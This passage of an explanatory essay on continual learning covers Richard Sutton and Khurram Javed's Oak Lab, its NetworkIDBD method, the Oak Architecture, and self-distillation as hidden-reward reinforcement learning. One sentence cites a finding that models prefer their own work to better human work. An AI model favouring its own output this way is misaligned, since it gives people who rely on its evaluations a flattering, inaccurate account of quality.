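In July 2026, Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton says in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that they still believe in reinforcement learning but consider current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains one of their complaints. Standard training methods spread the correction for each error across all of a network's parameters, so the network learns from noise as well as from real patterns. Oak Lab's alternative, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals help with prediction and gives credit only to those. In the company's tests, it found the real pattern when noise prevented the standard method from doing so. It also learns from data as it arrives,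 without storing it for later training. A method that worked this way at scale would address Patel's obstacle, since one workplace provides little data and much of it is noise.

*The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) describes Sutton's plan for a complete agent in which every part learns continually. The agent forms its own concepts in five steps. It picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns to predict what follows, and uses the prediction in its plans. An agent in a laboratory might learn to recognise an uncontaminated sample, practise producing one, and then plan experiments around how long that takes. Nobody would have to describe the skill beforehand, which would help where experts' knowledge is tacit.

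In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call it "a big mistake" to make up for scarce experience with artificial data. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. The hypothesis is an objection to Patel's "dreaming" if the model practises for long without returning to real work. It is a weaker objection to short rehearsals between working days, and Sutton's own agent also plans with a learned model of the world.

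According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton also argues that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own work to better human work fits his claim about evaluation. His conclusion about discovery is too strong, because AI systems have made major discoveries in mathematics, where a program can check each proof. It is more plausible for research whose value no program can check.

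Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Nobody has come close, and picking a pattern out of noise is much easier than doing professional work.

### What happens to the reward function

Self-distillation seems to do without a reward function, because nobody scores the attempts. But Shenfeld and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a hidden reward:

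reward = log(probability of the answer with the example in view) − log(probability without it)

An answer earns a reward of 1 if the expert's example makes it e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. This interpretation assumes that a model shown the example behaves roughly like the best version of itself that one training step could produce. On-policy distillation has a similar form, with the teacher's probabilities providing the reward. With these methods, nobody has to write a reward function, but training still increases a numerical reward.

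| Proposal | What corrects the model | What happens to the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities | The teacher replaces it |
| Self-distillation | An example, comment or session history | The model's own probabilities replace it |
| Updates from deployment, as Patel imagines them | Session history and a weekly verdict | The verdict decides which sessions to learn from |
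| Long context | The record of earlier work | The model doesn't use one on the job |
| Era of Experience | Measured effects on the world | It stays, with a new source |
| Oak Lab | Continual experience | It stays, with new learning methods |

Only the long-context proposal uses no rewards after the model is deployed. Even then, earlier training with rewards may be what makes the model good at learning from its context.

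The proposals could also work together, because comments arrive quickly and outcomes can later reveal mistakes in them. A fund could train a model on its managers' comments every week. Years later, once it had enough results to distinguish skill from luck, it could give more weight to the managers whose criticisms had proved right.
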